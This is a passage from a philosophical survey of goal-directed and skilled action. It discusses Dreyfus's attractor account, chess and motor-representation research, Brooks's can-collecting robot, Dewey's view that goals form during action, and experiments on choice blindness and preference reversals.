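Searle later protested that he had been analysing the logical structure of action, not describing how it feels. He also used "representation" very broadly, for any state with conditions of satisfaction, so he and Dreyfus disagree partly about what the word means. *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019) takes the central question to be whether people could put their practical know-how into propositions. Even if they could not, that would not show that they act without representing a goal. Webber (2002), in *Doing without representation*, argues that Dreyfus's considerations rule out only conceptual representations of the goal, and that a representation need not have a conceptual structure. A map, for example, can show where a hill is without containing a sentence about it.

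### A valley in place of a target

Dreyfus admits that reaching a goal without representing it still seems like magic. He compares it to the game in which one player searches for a hidden object while another calls out "hot" or "cold". The searcher doesn't need to know where the object is, but the other player does. If nothing in the tennis player's brain represents the finished stroke, it is hard to see what could provide the equivalent of those clues.

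Dreyfus answers with a theory from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, which describes the brain as moving through an energy landscape. Each possible state of a brain area has an energy, and the area tends to move from higher states to lower ones, as a ball rolls into a valley. The lowest point of a valley is an attractor. When an animal such as a rabbit repeatedly succeeds or fails in one type of situation, the connections between its neurons change and reshape the landscape. Later, a similar sight or smell puts the brain area near one of the valleys, and it settles towards the bottom. Dreyfus suggests that the player feels this settling as tension and relief.

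A landscape with a single valley shows how this works. Let *x* be the state of the system, and let the height of the landscape at *x* be

V(*x*) = ½(*x* − 20)²

The lowest point is at 20, and the slope at any point is *x* − 20. Suppose that at every step the system moves downhill by half the slope:

new *x* = *x* − ½ × (*x* − 20)

If *x* starts at 12, the slope is −8, so *x* rises by 4 to 16, and then moves to 18 and 19. The height falls from 32 to 8, then 2, then ½. A searcher who heard only these heights would know she was getting closer, but she would have to guess where to step next. The slope shows which way to go, which is the extra information Dreyfus thinks a landscape supplies.

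The numbers 12, 16, 18 and 19 are also the temperatures of the room with the heater, because the two rules are the same equation written in different ways. The heater compares the room with a stored target, and the ball only rolls downhill. Nobody could tell them apart from this sequence. Reading the equation more closely doesn't help either, since multiplying out the brackets gives

new *x* = ½*x* + 10

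A device that halves a number and adds 10 will produce the same sequence without storing 20 or calculating an error.

Finding out whether a system has a separate target requires interfering with it. Suppose an engineer wants both devices to approach 20 more slowly. In the heater, she changes the fraction of the error removed at each step from ½ to ¼. The room now goes from 12 to 14 to 15.5, still approaching 20. In the other device, she changes the fraction of its old value that *x* keeps from ½ to ¾. It now goes from 12 to 19 to 24.25, approaching 40. One part of the heater sets the temperature it approaches and another sets how fast, whereas in the other device the same two numbers determine both.

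Other facts would be relevant to whether the target represents something. The state that sets the target might be active while the system is doing something else, such as when a person works out whether a trip is worth making. Different movements might use the same state. Outcome devaluation experiments test whether a behaviour declines without further learning after its reward has become unattractive.

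Dreyfus had no facts of this kind. Freeman's model was about perception and learning, and Dreyfus only supposes that it applies to action. The model shows how a brain might produce a skilled stroke without a represented goal, but Dreyfus goes too far when he says that it supports Merleau-Ponty at the neurological level. He grants that an attractor represents in the "very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action. He rejects any stronger sense because he thinks nobody could become conscious of such a state. But here he assumes, like Searle, that an unconscious representation must be able to become conscious, which the heater's defenders have no reason to accept.

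### Fast chess and thinking experts

Dreyfus supports his account of expertise with a claim about fast chess. He says excellent players can make a move every 5 to 10 seconds, or even faster, "without any serious degradation in performance", and that at that speed they must rely almost entirely on intuition.

In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003), Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to find the blunders that the same 23 grandmasters made in hundreds of serious rapid and slow games. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders in the rapid games, and the blunders were larger. Rapid chess allows far more than ten seconds for an average move, so Dreyfus's players would have had even less time to think.

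Dreyfus could reasonably reply that a grandmaster playing rapidly still beats almost everybody, and that the loss of strength isn't "serious". This suggests that much of a grandmaster's strength doesn't depend on long analysis. But the data are evidence against the stronger claim that intuition makes analysis nearly unnecessary. A player with a few seconds may also look a move or two ahead, so good fast play doesn't prove that the player relies on intuition alone.

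The study also included rapid blindfold games, in which players cannot see the board. They blundered no more often in these games than in ordinary rapid games, and their blunders were no larger. Dreyfus holds that the world is its own best representation, but a blindfolded player has no board to look at and must keep track of the pieces internally. This is good evidence that a representation can guide expert play, although it is a representation of the present position rather than of a goal.

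Brain scans haven't settled whether experts act without representations. Dreyfus discusses a 2001 study in which bursts of activity appeared mainly in the medial temporal lobe of amateur chess players and more often in the frontal and parietal cortices of grandmasters. The researchers concluded that grandmasters were retrieving chunks of expert memory. Dreyfus objects that the results show only that the two groups use different mechanisms. He is right, but that difference doesn't show that experts do without representations either.

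Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often perform well while thinking about what they are doing. Her opponents cite experiments in which skilled footballers dribble worse when they have to monitor which side of the foot last touched the ball. Montero replies that players don't normally track this. The experiments may therefore show only that an unfamiliar task distracts players, not that thinking about the game does.

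Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain (2016) propose in *Cognition in Skilled Action* that deliberate and automatic control usually work together. Practice makes the details of a movement more automatic, which frees attention for strategy and for anything unusual in the situation. On this view, Dreyfus's expert driver may ease off the accelerator without thinking about his foot while he considers whether to let a lorry merge.

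Cappuccio and Wheeler cite an example from Sutton's earlier work on cricket. In one-day matches in 2005, the batsman Andrew Strauss more than once planned to step well across the line of Jason Gillespie's bowling and use the ball's pace to lift it over a fielding position behind him. He made one kind of shot more likely before the ball arrived and left its execution to his training. The priority claim fits his choice of shot, even if nothing in him represented the final angle of the bat.

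Cappuccio and Wheeler's main case is King George VI, who repeated tongue twisters to control his stutter before he broadcast the news that Britain was at war. They argue that the studio discouraged him from speaking instead of prompting him to, so he had to create a more favourable setting. His routine indicated a situation that didn't yet exist, so they count it as a minimal representation. This interpretation may be unnecessary, since the tongue twisters could have worked by calming him or loosening his mouth. But the rest of the case is still a problem for anyone who thinks the situation always elicits the skilled response, because the King spoke even though his situation discouraged it.

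Dreyfus can reply that the King was not acting in flow, since he limits his account to skilled coping in flow. He adds that some absorbed activities, such as conversation, don't seem to reduce a tension. With these limits, the cases of the King and the batsman no longer contradict his account, but it covers much less of intelligent action than his paper's opening claims suggest.

Even absorbed action needs something to select among the actions a situation invites. Cappuccio and Wheeler discuss patients with utilisation behaviour, who respond to whatever is in front of them and may start making a bed simply because they see it, even in someone else's house. Erik Rietveld, who shares Dreyfus's approach, thinks these patients have lost a feel for the wider situation, while Cappuccio and Wheeler think they can no longer separate one context from another. A defender of the standard view could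 add that most people leave the bed alone because they came to the house for something else.

### Goals in the motor system

Even if the player's goal is not conscious, it might still be present in the processes that control her movements. Shaun Gallagher doubts this. In *Are minimal representations still representations?* (2008), he prefers to explain action by a self-organising system in which many processes continuously influence one another.

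Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, develops the argument with the example of catching a fast ball. The catcher's fingers turn up or down as the ball approaches. The philosopher Mark Rowlands calls these adjustments representational because they track the ball and can get it wrong. Gallagher replies that a representation should also be able to occur apart from the thing it stands for. The catcher's nervous system may predict where his hand will be a moment later, but that prediction depends on constantly updated information from his eyes and hand. He can imagine a catch at home, but then he is not catching anything. Gallagher adds that occurring apart from an object isn't the same as being wrong about it, since someone who imagines an action he will never perform makes no mistake.

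Wheeler (2008), in *Minimal Representing*, answers that action-oriented representations are useful and needn't pass this test. They describe the surroundings from the agent's own position and in terms of what it can do there. One of his examples is Toto, a robot that the computer scientist Maja Mataric built. If Toto's sonar kept detecting something close on its right while its compass bearing stayed the same, the robot stored a "right wall". It linked such landmarks into a map and used the map to find its way around an office. Toto is a stronger case of representation than Wheeler's definition requires, because its map included places where it was not.

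Wheeler agrees with Gallagher that some systems contain no representations. If every part continually changes what every other part does, no part has a stable function, so none counts as a representation. Wheeler and Gallagher disagree about how much real-time action works this way, and only research on particular systems can settle the question.

Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia made the most direct case for represented goals in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* (2014). They argued that the motor system represents outcomes, such as grasping an object, as well as joint movements. A 2008 experiment with monkeys by Maria Alessandra Umiltà and colleagues supports this view. The monkeys learned to pick up food with ordinary pliers, whose tips close when the hand closes, and with reversed pliers, whose tips close when the hand opens. Many neurons in the monkeys'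 motor areas that were active when the ordinary pliers closed on the food were also active when the reversed pliers did, although the hand was making the opposite movement.

Something in the motor system stays the same when the movement changes but the outcome does not. The equation for the valley could not have shown this kind of fact. Gallagher could object that the neurons are part of an ongoing grasp and so do not represent anything apart from it. But he mentions Marc Jeannerod's evidence that imagining an action activates the same patterns in the brain as performing it. He replies that a process is no longer part of the action once it runs apart from the action. This may be true, but the same pattern could still represent a grasp in both cases.

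The outcomes in these experiments are small and immediate. A monkey whose motor system represents closing the pliers on a piece of food may not represent finishing its meal, and a tennis player's motor system may represent a stroke but not the match. Butterfill and Sinigaglia think intentions represent more distant outcomes, in a different format from motor representations. They therefore have to explain how an intention to win the point selects a motor representation that fits it. *Practical representation* also draws on models of motor control and argues that any plausible theory of skill must include representations suited to guiding action.

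### A robot that collects cans

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already used the title *Intelligence without Representation* for a paper published eleven years before Dreyfus's. He argued that a robot could act intelligently by continually sensing its surroundings, without building a central model of them. The best example is Herbert, a robot that his student Jonathan Connell programmed to wander around offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and take empty drink cans from people's desks.

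The robot Herbert had no plan for collecting a can. One set of processes detected can-like shapes and drove Herbert until its arm was in front of one, but sent the arm no message. The arm's own processes monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, the hand grasped it and the arm drew back as if Herbert had found the can on its own.

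No part of Herbert had to represent the result of fetching a can, although an observer would naturally say that it was looking for cans, and this would help her predict what it did next. Its can detector contained a test for what counted as a can, as the carpenter has a test for a flush nail. But the detector was there to find cans already in front of it, and it didn't represent Herbert's having one. Herbert therefore shows that a machine can do something useful and flexible without representing its overall goal. It doesn't show that people do many things this way, since people can also explain what they are looking for and plan how to find it.

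Dreyfus thought that human-like skill required a body. He argued that everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a neural network must learn which similarities matter to people. Human bodies help with this because they determine what people can reach, what they often come across and what satisfies them. In 2002, he expected networks without bodies to look "hopelessly stupid" in the human world. In 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Dreyfus's prediction has failed, but this doesn't show whether skilled action needs a represented goal.

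### What counts as success

If Herbert drops a can, Connell can say that it has failed, but it is harder to say what makes this a failure for Herbert. A represented goal would provide a standard, because the agent succeeds when the world matches the goal. Anyone who explains skilled action without represented goals has to find another standard.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also treat goals as attractors, but they reject the simplest version of this idea, in which an agent's goal is whatever state it settles into, because the agent could then never fail. A player who hit the ball into the net would have reached her goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die.

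Barandiaran and Rama's solution starts from the way living things keep themselves going. A heart that pumps too slowly is working badly because it and the rest of the body rely on each other. They think that a person's habits depend on one another in a similar way. When someone reaches for the handle of a fridge, the movement of her arm depends on her legs holding her up and her hand opening in time. An action goes wrong when these parts fail to fit together, or when it fails to serve the further goals that depend on it. The ultimate standard is whether the agent can maintain this web of habits, which makes up much of who she is.

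They also require the goal to shape the behaviour from beginning to end. A man who comes across a 50-euro note in the street did not walk there to find it, but he does bend down to pick it up. An agent with a goal adjusts to obstacles. If she fails, she tries again in a suitable way or gives up, and giving up changes what she does next. Herbert would do well on part of this test, because it could try again when its hand was empty. But nothing else in Herbert depended on cans. It could have wandered the offices forever without finding one, and the failure would have made no difference to it.

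Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between two attractors. Earlier reaches have made moving towards A habitual, while short-term memory of the toy pulls towards B. Infants do better if they search standing instead of sitting, which suggests that the mistake depends partly on posture and movement, not only on what they believe about the toy.

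This explains how an infant can settle on A and still be wrong. She wants the toy, and infants look more at the people around them after a failed search, as if the result surprised them. But the explanation relies on her memory of a toy she can't see. A state that stands for something hidden and guides her towards it is close to being a representation, even if a theorist calls it an attractor. Barandiaran and Rama say that each moment of a goal-directed action must somehow imply the rest of it, and they allow that other theorists may call this a representation or a disposition.

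The standard of self-maintenance is also hard to apply to people who set out to change themselves. Locke's drunkard resolves to give up the tavern, although drinking is one of his strongest habits. Barandiaran and Rama can say that his drinking threatens the rest of his life. But if he wanted to leave that life behind as well, they would have to explain why achieving his new aim should count as a success by the standard of his old web of habits.

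Impossible goals are harder to explain without representation. Barandiaran and Rama mention a migrating bird that flies to a breeding ground where it can no longer survive. The bird needn't represent the place as a good one, because past journeys may explain its route. Their other example is a musician who dreams of performing in a famous concert hall that no longer exists, and trains for it. He has never played there, and the hall can't prompt his movements. It is difficult to explain why he is practising for that hall rather than another unless he can think about that hall.

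## Goals that form during action

The musician who trains for a vanished concert hall has a goal in mind before he starts to practise, but much purposeful activity begins without one. The American philosopher John Dewey argued that people are usually already doing something when they acquire an aim, and that they acquire it because they have run into a difficulty. He developed this view in works ranging from an 1896 article on reflexes to his book *Theory of Valuation* (1939). It directly challenges the priority claim, which says that an agent settles on a goal before starting the action that serves it.

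### The child and the candle

In the 1890s, many psychologists explained behaviour by the reflex arc, in which a stimulus produces a sensation and the sensation leads to a movement. In William James's example, a child sees a candle flame and reaches for it, then feels the burn and pulls her hand back. John Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), accepted this as a rough practical description but objected that it starts too late. The child is already looking when she sees the light, and the movements of her head and eyes help to determine what she sees. She has to keep looking at the flame to guide her hand. Looking and reaching are therefore parts of one activity, which Dewey called a coordination. Even the burn belongs to it, because the child now sees the light as something that will hurt if she touches it.

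What a person is already doing also affects how they experience a stimulus. Dewey observed that a sudden noise is a different experience for someone reading a book than for someone hunting, or keeping watch in a dark place on a lonely night. A psychologist whose account begins with the noise leaves out the activity that made it important.

The article's discussion of hesitation matters most for goals. Suppose that when the child reached for bright lights before, she sometimes enjoyed playing with them, sometimes found something good to eat, and sometimes burned herself. This time she starts to reach, then stops. She doesn't know what kind of light it is, and so whether to go on, so she looks at it more carefully. While her reaching went smoothly, she had no reason to examine the light. "The end to follow is, in this sense, the stimulus," Dewey wrote, meaning that doubt about what to do next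 makes her study what is in front of her. George Herbert Mead, a philosopher and colleague of Dewey's, described this as a conflict in *Suggestions Toward A Theory of the Philosophical Disciplines* (1900). A child who has both played with bright objects and burned her fingers has at least two conflicting tendencies to act.

Dewey also described what he called the psychological or historical fallacy, the mistake of taking something true only of a finished process and reading it back into the process that led there. He was criticising theories of sensation, but the warning applies equally to goals. Once somebody has finished a piece of work, all the steps seem to lead to the result, and it is easy to suppose that she was aiming at it from the first step.

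The article contains no experiment, and its example doesn't rule out the standard view, since the child may have wanted to grasp the bright thing from the moment she began to reach. Dong and Chen (2022), in *Deweyan Reflex Arc*, note that cognitive scientists still use the article frequently. But its main lesson, that movement shapes sensation as well as the other way round, doesn't establish when goals form.

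### How an end-in-view forms

Dewey extended the argument to adult purposes in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). An end-in-view is a foreseen consequence that gets a person acting again after she has stopped to think. Dewey wrote that such ends "arise and function within action". In his example, people first threw things as a natural reaction to some situation. They noticed the results, liked some of them, and began to throw with those results in mind. Later they set up targets, which made throwing more interesting.

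Dewey gives a similar account of infants in *Theory of Valuation*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* explains, a hungry newborn cries without any idea of what crying will achieve. Somebody feeds it, and after a while it connects crying with being fed. When it then cries because it expects food, it acts for the first time with an end in view.

When an adult can no longer rely on habit, she deliberates about what to do. *Human Nature and Conduct* calls this a "dramatic rehearsal" of possible actions. She tries each one out in her imagination, where a mistake does no harm, until she finds one she can carry through without meeting an obstacle. A sailor, for example, keeps deliberating while she pictures rocks and gales, and sets out once she pictures open sea and a good wind.

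A wish can come much earlier than an aim. People wished they could fly long before they could do anything about it, and Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* says that the wish became an aim only after they had studied how a bird, though heavier than air, stays up. He also says that people are "always biased beings", who deliberate because they have more preferences than they can satisfy. He therefore claims that people start out with wants but no settled goal, and that they settle on one partly by finding out what they can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Dewey's word "desire" is closer to what philosophers now call an intention or a plan.

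Learning what it would take to reach a goal can also change the goal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She considers jumping, then looks for something to use as a bridge. The only log long enough is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance and could be badly hurt if she fell. Getting to the lake now seems less attractive. If she also notices a hungry-looking bear on the other side, she may be glad to stay where she is. The General Problem Solver would have kept the lake as its main goal and searched for another way across. On Dewey's view, the woman also learns whether the lake is worth the trouble by searching for a way across.

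*Theory of Valuation* mocks the opposite view by retelling Charles Lamb's story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners touch the pigs, lick their scorched fingers and like the taste. From then on they build houses, shut pigs in them and burn the houses down, with a definite end in mind but no thought for what they lose in reaching it.

A critic can fairly object that Dewey tends to conflate goals with plans. When the walker stops thinking about jumping and looks for a log, she changes her plan but keeps her goal. She changes her goal only when she gives up on reaching the lake. To count against the priority claim, an example must involve a change of goal.

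### From a bookcase to a bench

Suppose Ruth has a stack of old oak floorboards and wants to make a bookcase for her hall. She planes the first board and finds a split running along a third of it. She checks the others, saws off the worst ends, and is left with boards too short for the bookcase she drew. She considers a narrower bookcase, but when she stands a board against the wall, she sees that the bookcase would cover the light switch. She lays two boards across a pair of trestles while she thinks, and when she sits on them to take off her boots, she realises that the hall has nowhere to sit.

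She decides to make a bench. The split board she had put aside is long enough for the seat, and she can stop the split from spreading by setting small wooden keys into it. She means to hide the keys underneath, but the first one looks so good that she cuts the rest from darker wood and sets them in the top, where they will show.

Her aim of making a bookcase explains how she measured the boards that morning, but not why she cut the keys. She cut them to make a bench, an aim she didn't have until she sat down. A visitor who saw only the bench might suppose that she had planed the boards to make it, which would be an instance of Dewey's historical fallacy. She began the keys to save the board, but by the time she finished them she also cared about how they looked.

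Each aim still came before the steps it explains. She wanted a bookcase before she measured, and she wanted a bench before she cut the keys. As with the woman who crosses the floor and then opens the window, the example counts against the claim that goals come before actions only if we treat the whole day's work as one action.

### Joas and March on goals that come first

The German sociologist Hans Joas used Dewey's argument to criticise the theories of action common in sociology and economics. In *The Creativity of Action* (1992, English translation 1996), he argued that these theories rest on three assumptions: that people act to achieve purposes, that they control their own bodies, and that they are independent of other people and of their surroundings. He thought the first assumption wrongly implies that a person works out a goal by thinking and then acts to achieve it. According to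 Joas, people's bodies and habits already incline them towards some things and away from others, and people form goals by reflecting on these tendencies when a situation gets in the way. He therefore started his explanation of action from the situation instead of from means and ends.

On Joas's view, sitting down on the boards is a typical way for an aim to arise. Someone who thinks goals come before action could reply that Ruth's tired legs suggest she already had the goal and only became aware of it. That depends on how definite the tendency was. A bench would relieve tired legs, but so would a chair in the next room or an early end to the day's work. Her tiredness made her open to the idea of a seat, but she had not yet settled on one.

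*Ends and Means in Planning* describes good planning as selecting a course of action that is likely to attain the planner's ends, and expected utility theory similarly starts from values the agent already has. James March criticised theories of choice for this kind of assumption. In his 1971 essay on the technology of foolishness, he called descriptions in which goals come first and action comes later "frequently radically wrong". According to the handout *The Technology of Foolishness*, he saw the preexistence of purpose as one of three articles of faith in his society. The other two were that people act consistently with their beliefs and social roles, and that they decide by projecting the effects of their options, without relying on intuition or tradition.

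March's best argument compares adults with children. Parents often get a child to do things he doesn't want to do, because they expect him to come to value those things. March complained that theories of adult choice treat this development of goals as finished, although adults also find out what they want partly by choosing and living with the results.

March concluded from this that people and organisations should occasionally be able to act without a good reason, as Jacobs and Statler (2004) report in *Towards a Technology of Foolishness*. He recommended play, in which people temporarily drop some of their usual rules to see what other rules might be like. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* interprets his whole career as an argument that organisations need both rational procedures and sensible foolishness.

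Jacobs and Statler tried the idea with the strategy team of a European telecommunications company. After a merger, the team was confused about what it should be doing. At a two-day workshop in February 2001, its members built models of the company and its competitors from more than 3,000 toy construction pieces, then asked what would happen if, for example, a key competitor disappeared from the table. The workshop shows how somebody might apply March's advice, but it is poor evidence against priority, since the team had arranged it to explore the company's strategic challenges. The advice itself has a similar problem, because someone who acts in order to discover new goals already has the goal of discovering them. March's comparison with children avoids this problem, because a child can learn to like something without trying to.

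### People and a photocopier

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, examined what happens when a machine's designers assume that its users are following a plan. The machine was a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Users first answered questions about the job, such as whether the original was bound and whether the copies should be two-sided. The system then selected a plan for that job and displayed the instructions for the first step. When its sensors detected the expected action, it displayed the next step. In effect, the system identified what users were doing by matching their actions to steps in the plan.

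Suchman filmed people using the machine for the first time. They worked in pairs, so that their conversation would show how they understood what was happening. She then set out each session in columns. One listed the actions the machine could detect, another listed the talk, glances and gestures it couldn't, and others listed what the machine displayed and the designers' reasons for it. The machine could detect little besides events such as a button being pressed or a cover closing. The users worked out most of what to do by talking to each other, which the machine couldn't follow.

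One job was to make two-sided copies of a bound document. The automatic feeder took only loose sheets, so the plan required users to photocopy every page first and then put those copies through the feeder. After they copied one page, the system displayed the same instructions for the next. Some users thought this meant their first attempt had failed, which would have been a sensible conclusion if a person had repeated the instructions to them. At other times, users made a mistake that the sensors registered as the correct action. The system moved on, the users took the new instruction as a sign that they had done the right thing, and the mistake became apparent only later, when it was hard to trace.

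The study is good evidence that people don't simply carry out a prepared sequence of steps, since users often found out what an instruction meant by trying something and seeing what happened. It is much weaker evidence against the view that goals come before action, because the users knew what copies they had to make before they touched the machine. Suchman's opening example, borrowed from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin, shows how someone can have a goal without planning the steps. A European navigator charts a course and tries to keep to it. A navigator from the Truk islands in the Pacific chooses an island before he leaves, but sets out without a charted course and responds to wind, waves and stars as he goes. At any moment he can point towards the island, though he can't say exactly how he will get there.

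Suchman accepted that plans are useful. A canoeist who studies a set of rapids and decides to keep to the left is more likely to enter them from a good position, but after that she has to respond to the water. In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied to the movement that Suchman's book had encouraged. They argued that planning programs can also respond to their surroundings and revise their plans as they go. They were right that the failures of one help system, with few sensors and a fixed procedure, don't discredit planning in general.

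### Stockings and swapped photographs

If people's goals change while they act, the goals they report afterwards may not be the ones they started with. Several psychology experiments seem relevant, and writers sometimes cite them all as evidence that people make up their goals after the fact. That can mean either that people misreport goals they had or that they had no goal, or none definite enough to report.

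Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known study of this kind in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In a shop, 52 people examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everybody denied that it might have had an effect when the researchers suggested it.

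These shoppers had a clear goal, because the researchers had asked them to find the best pair. At most, they were wrong about the reasons for their choice. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) doubt even this in a critical review of research on unconscious influences. They suggest that people may have inspected the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. If so, position affected the choice only through successive comparisons of quality, and a shopper who said she chose on quality was partly right.

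Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Three times per participant, he used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13 per cent of these trials. The figure rose to no more than 26 per cent when the researchers also counted people who later said they had suspected something. Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

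The man cannot have chosen the first face for its earrings, so his explanation was false, though he seems to have believed it. He resembles Davidson's poisoner, who is sincerely wrong about his motive, and Davidson's causalism already allows for such mistakes. Something had still made the man prefer one face to the other before the swap, but we can't tell from his explanation what it was.

The explanations people gave for swapped and unswapped photographs were equally emotional, specific and certain. People may therefore also make up their explanations when nobody has tricked them. But a true memory can sound the same as an invention the speaker believes, so the comparison doesn't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

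Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment and added an interview that helped participants recall how they had chosen. Interviewed participants detected the swap about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about a third without the interview. Many people seem able to recover something about how they chose, but don't normally try to. This supports the first conclusion, that people had reasons and misreported them. In other tasks, people report their reasons fairly well without such help. Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) asked people how heavily they had weighed the different features of the options they chose between, and compared the answers with weights estimated from their choices. Many of the answers were quite accurate.

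The later effects of choice blindness do provide some support for Dewey. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked 140 participants for their opinions on political issues and secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had been asked to give arguments for the answers. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results. People came to hold an opinion partly by defending it, much as Dewey's throwers came to want a result by producing it. However, an opinion is not yet a goal, and anyone who later votes according to the new opinion already holds it before voting.

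### Two bets

The clearest evidence that people sometimes lack a settled preference comes from experiments that don't ask for explanations at all. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets like these:

- The safe bet has a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2.

On average, the safe bet is worth $3.95 (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and the long shot is worth $3.94 (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2). Participants first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Many who had chosen the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

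If people had a fixed value for each bet and consulted it both times, they would choose the bet they priced higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed instead that the question affects how people reach an answer. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, which favours the long shot. When they choose, they give more weight to the chances of winning. In 2021, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and found that they gave relatively more attention to the sums of money when setting prices than when choosing.

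Lichtenstein and Slovic found these reversals again in 1973 among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino who were playing with their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) set out to discredit the effect, but it persisted when participants' earnings depended on their answers. Another possible explanation is that people have stable but circular preferences, preferring the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to a sum of cash, and the cash to the safe bet. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) tested this and attributed only about 10 per cent of reversals to circular preferences. Most of the others occurred because people overpriced the long shot.

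Many of the participants therefore had no settled ranking of the two bets before somebody asked them for one. They still had a goal, since they wanted to win money throughout, and both of their answers make sense as attempts to do so. But they hadn't settled how much chance of winning they would give up for a bigger prize.

Experience can reduce the inconsistency. Cox and Grether (1996) found that the usual pattern of reversals faded when participants valued the bets repeatedly in a certain kind of auction. Plott explains this by proposing that people have underlying preferences and discover them through practice. Dewey would more naturally say that practice helps to form the preferences. Both accounts predict that people will become more consistent, so we can't tell from the auctions which is right.

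### A general goal filled in later

A defender of the priority claim can accept nearly everything above and reply that in each case a general goal came first. Ruth wanted something useful for her hall before she touched the boards. The gamblers wanted money, and the photocopier's users wanted copies. On Bratman's account, people normally settle a plan's outline first and fill in the details as they go. Somebody who has decided to go to Daytona Beach has a goal, even if she hasn't chosen a hotel. The priority claim requires her to have settled on a goal, but that goal can be general.

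The strongest reply to Dewey is that action without a goal isn't yet intelligent, and he had already conceded part of it. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he writes that people act intelligently, "or have an end", once they think of throwing in terms of its outcome. The first people to throw things had no such end, and neither did the newborn who cries without expecting food. Both cases show where goals may come from, but by Dewey's own standard neither is an example of intelligent action without a goal.

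The reply works only if the general goal would have excluded some other action. "Something for the hall" excludes a garden gate. If Ruth had made a gate, a defender could say that she had really wanted to use up the boards, and if she had sold them, that she had really wanted to improve her life. The defender would then be choosing the goal to fit the result, which is Dewey's historical fallacy again. To avoid this, we need evidence from before the change that Ruth had the general goal. If she measured the hall before planing anything, and would have bought new boards had the old ones been rotten, then she did want something for the hall. The woman who leaves her chair out of restlessness and ends up opening a window is a harder case. One could say that she wanted to be comfortable, but that would fit almost anything she might have done next.

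Even a genuine general goal may not determine the specific one. In the nursery-school example, the father's subgoals follow from his main goal once he knows what is wrong with the car. Ruth's bench doesn't follow that way from "something for the hall", because a narrow bookcase on another wall would also have fit that description. A defender can answer that she must already have valued a seat more than books, so she only had to apply her existing priorities to the boards she had.

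The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the idea that goals can form during action, using the example of a man buying a suit. He usually cares more about durability and price than about style. But he needs this suit for job interviews, and if he gets the job, he will earn more and may come to like different clothes. He can't work out from his usual priorities how much style should count now. He has to decide while comparing actual suits, and he may come away caring more about style than he did before.

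Some of this follows from an earlier goal, since he wants the job and employers may be impressed by a good suit. Dewey also admitted that deliberation has to stop at things a person simply holds dear. The walker at the ditch didn't acquire her fear of injury by thinking about the log. But people can have values without having ranked them, and the experiments with bets suggest that this is often the case. Someone can therefore have a general goal and earlier values but still not have decided between a bench and a bookcase.

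One of Dewey's claims holds despite the reply. The specific goal that explains the details of an action often forms after the activity has begun, as the agent learns what is possible and what it would require, and it may not follow from anything she had settled earlier. This refutes the priority claim that every specific goal is fixed in advance, but not the weaker one that a goal of some kind comes before each step it explains.

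Dewey's more sweeping statements are less convincing. *Human Nature and Conduct* says that, strictly speaking, "present action is not a means to a remote end". But a traveller who books a hotel for next month is using a present action as a means to a remote end. Dewey could correctly answer that her arrival will start further activities, as reaching a harbour does for a sailor, but she is still booking the room for the sake of the trip.

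Dewey's argument is also largely compatible with the representation and causal claims. An end-in-view is a consequence that a person foresees, so she represents it before it happens, and this representation helps cause her to resume acting. Dewey differs from the standard view mainly over when the representation forms and how long it lasts.

The reply is weakest when the general goal also changes. Suppose Ruth finishes the bench, finds she enjoyed the planing more than she enjoys having somewhere to sit, and buys more boards with nothing in mind to make. Her wish for something in the hall explains why she started but not why she goes on.

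## Rational action whose end lies within the activity

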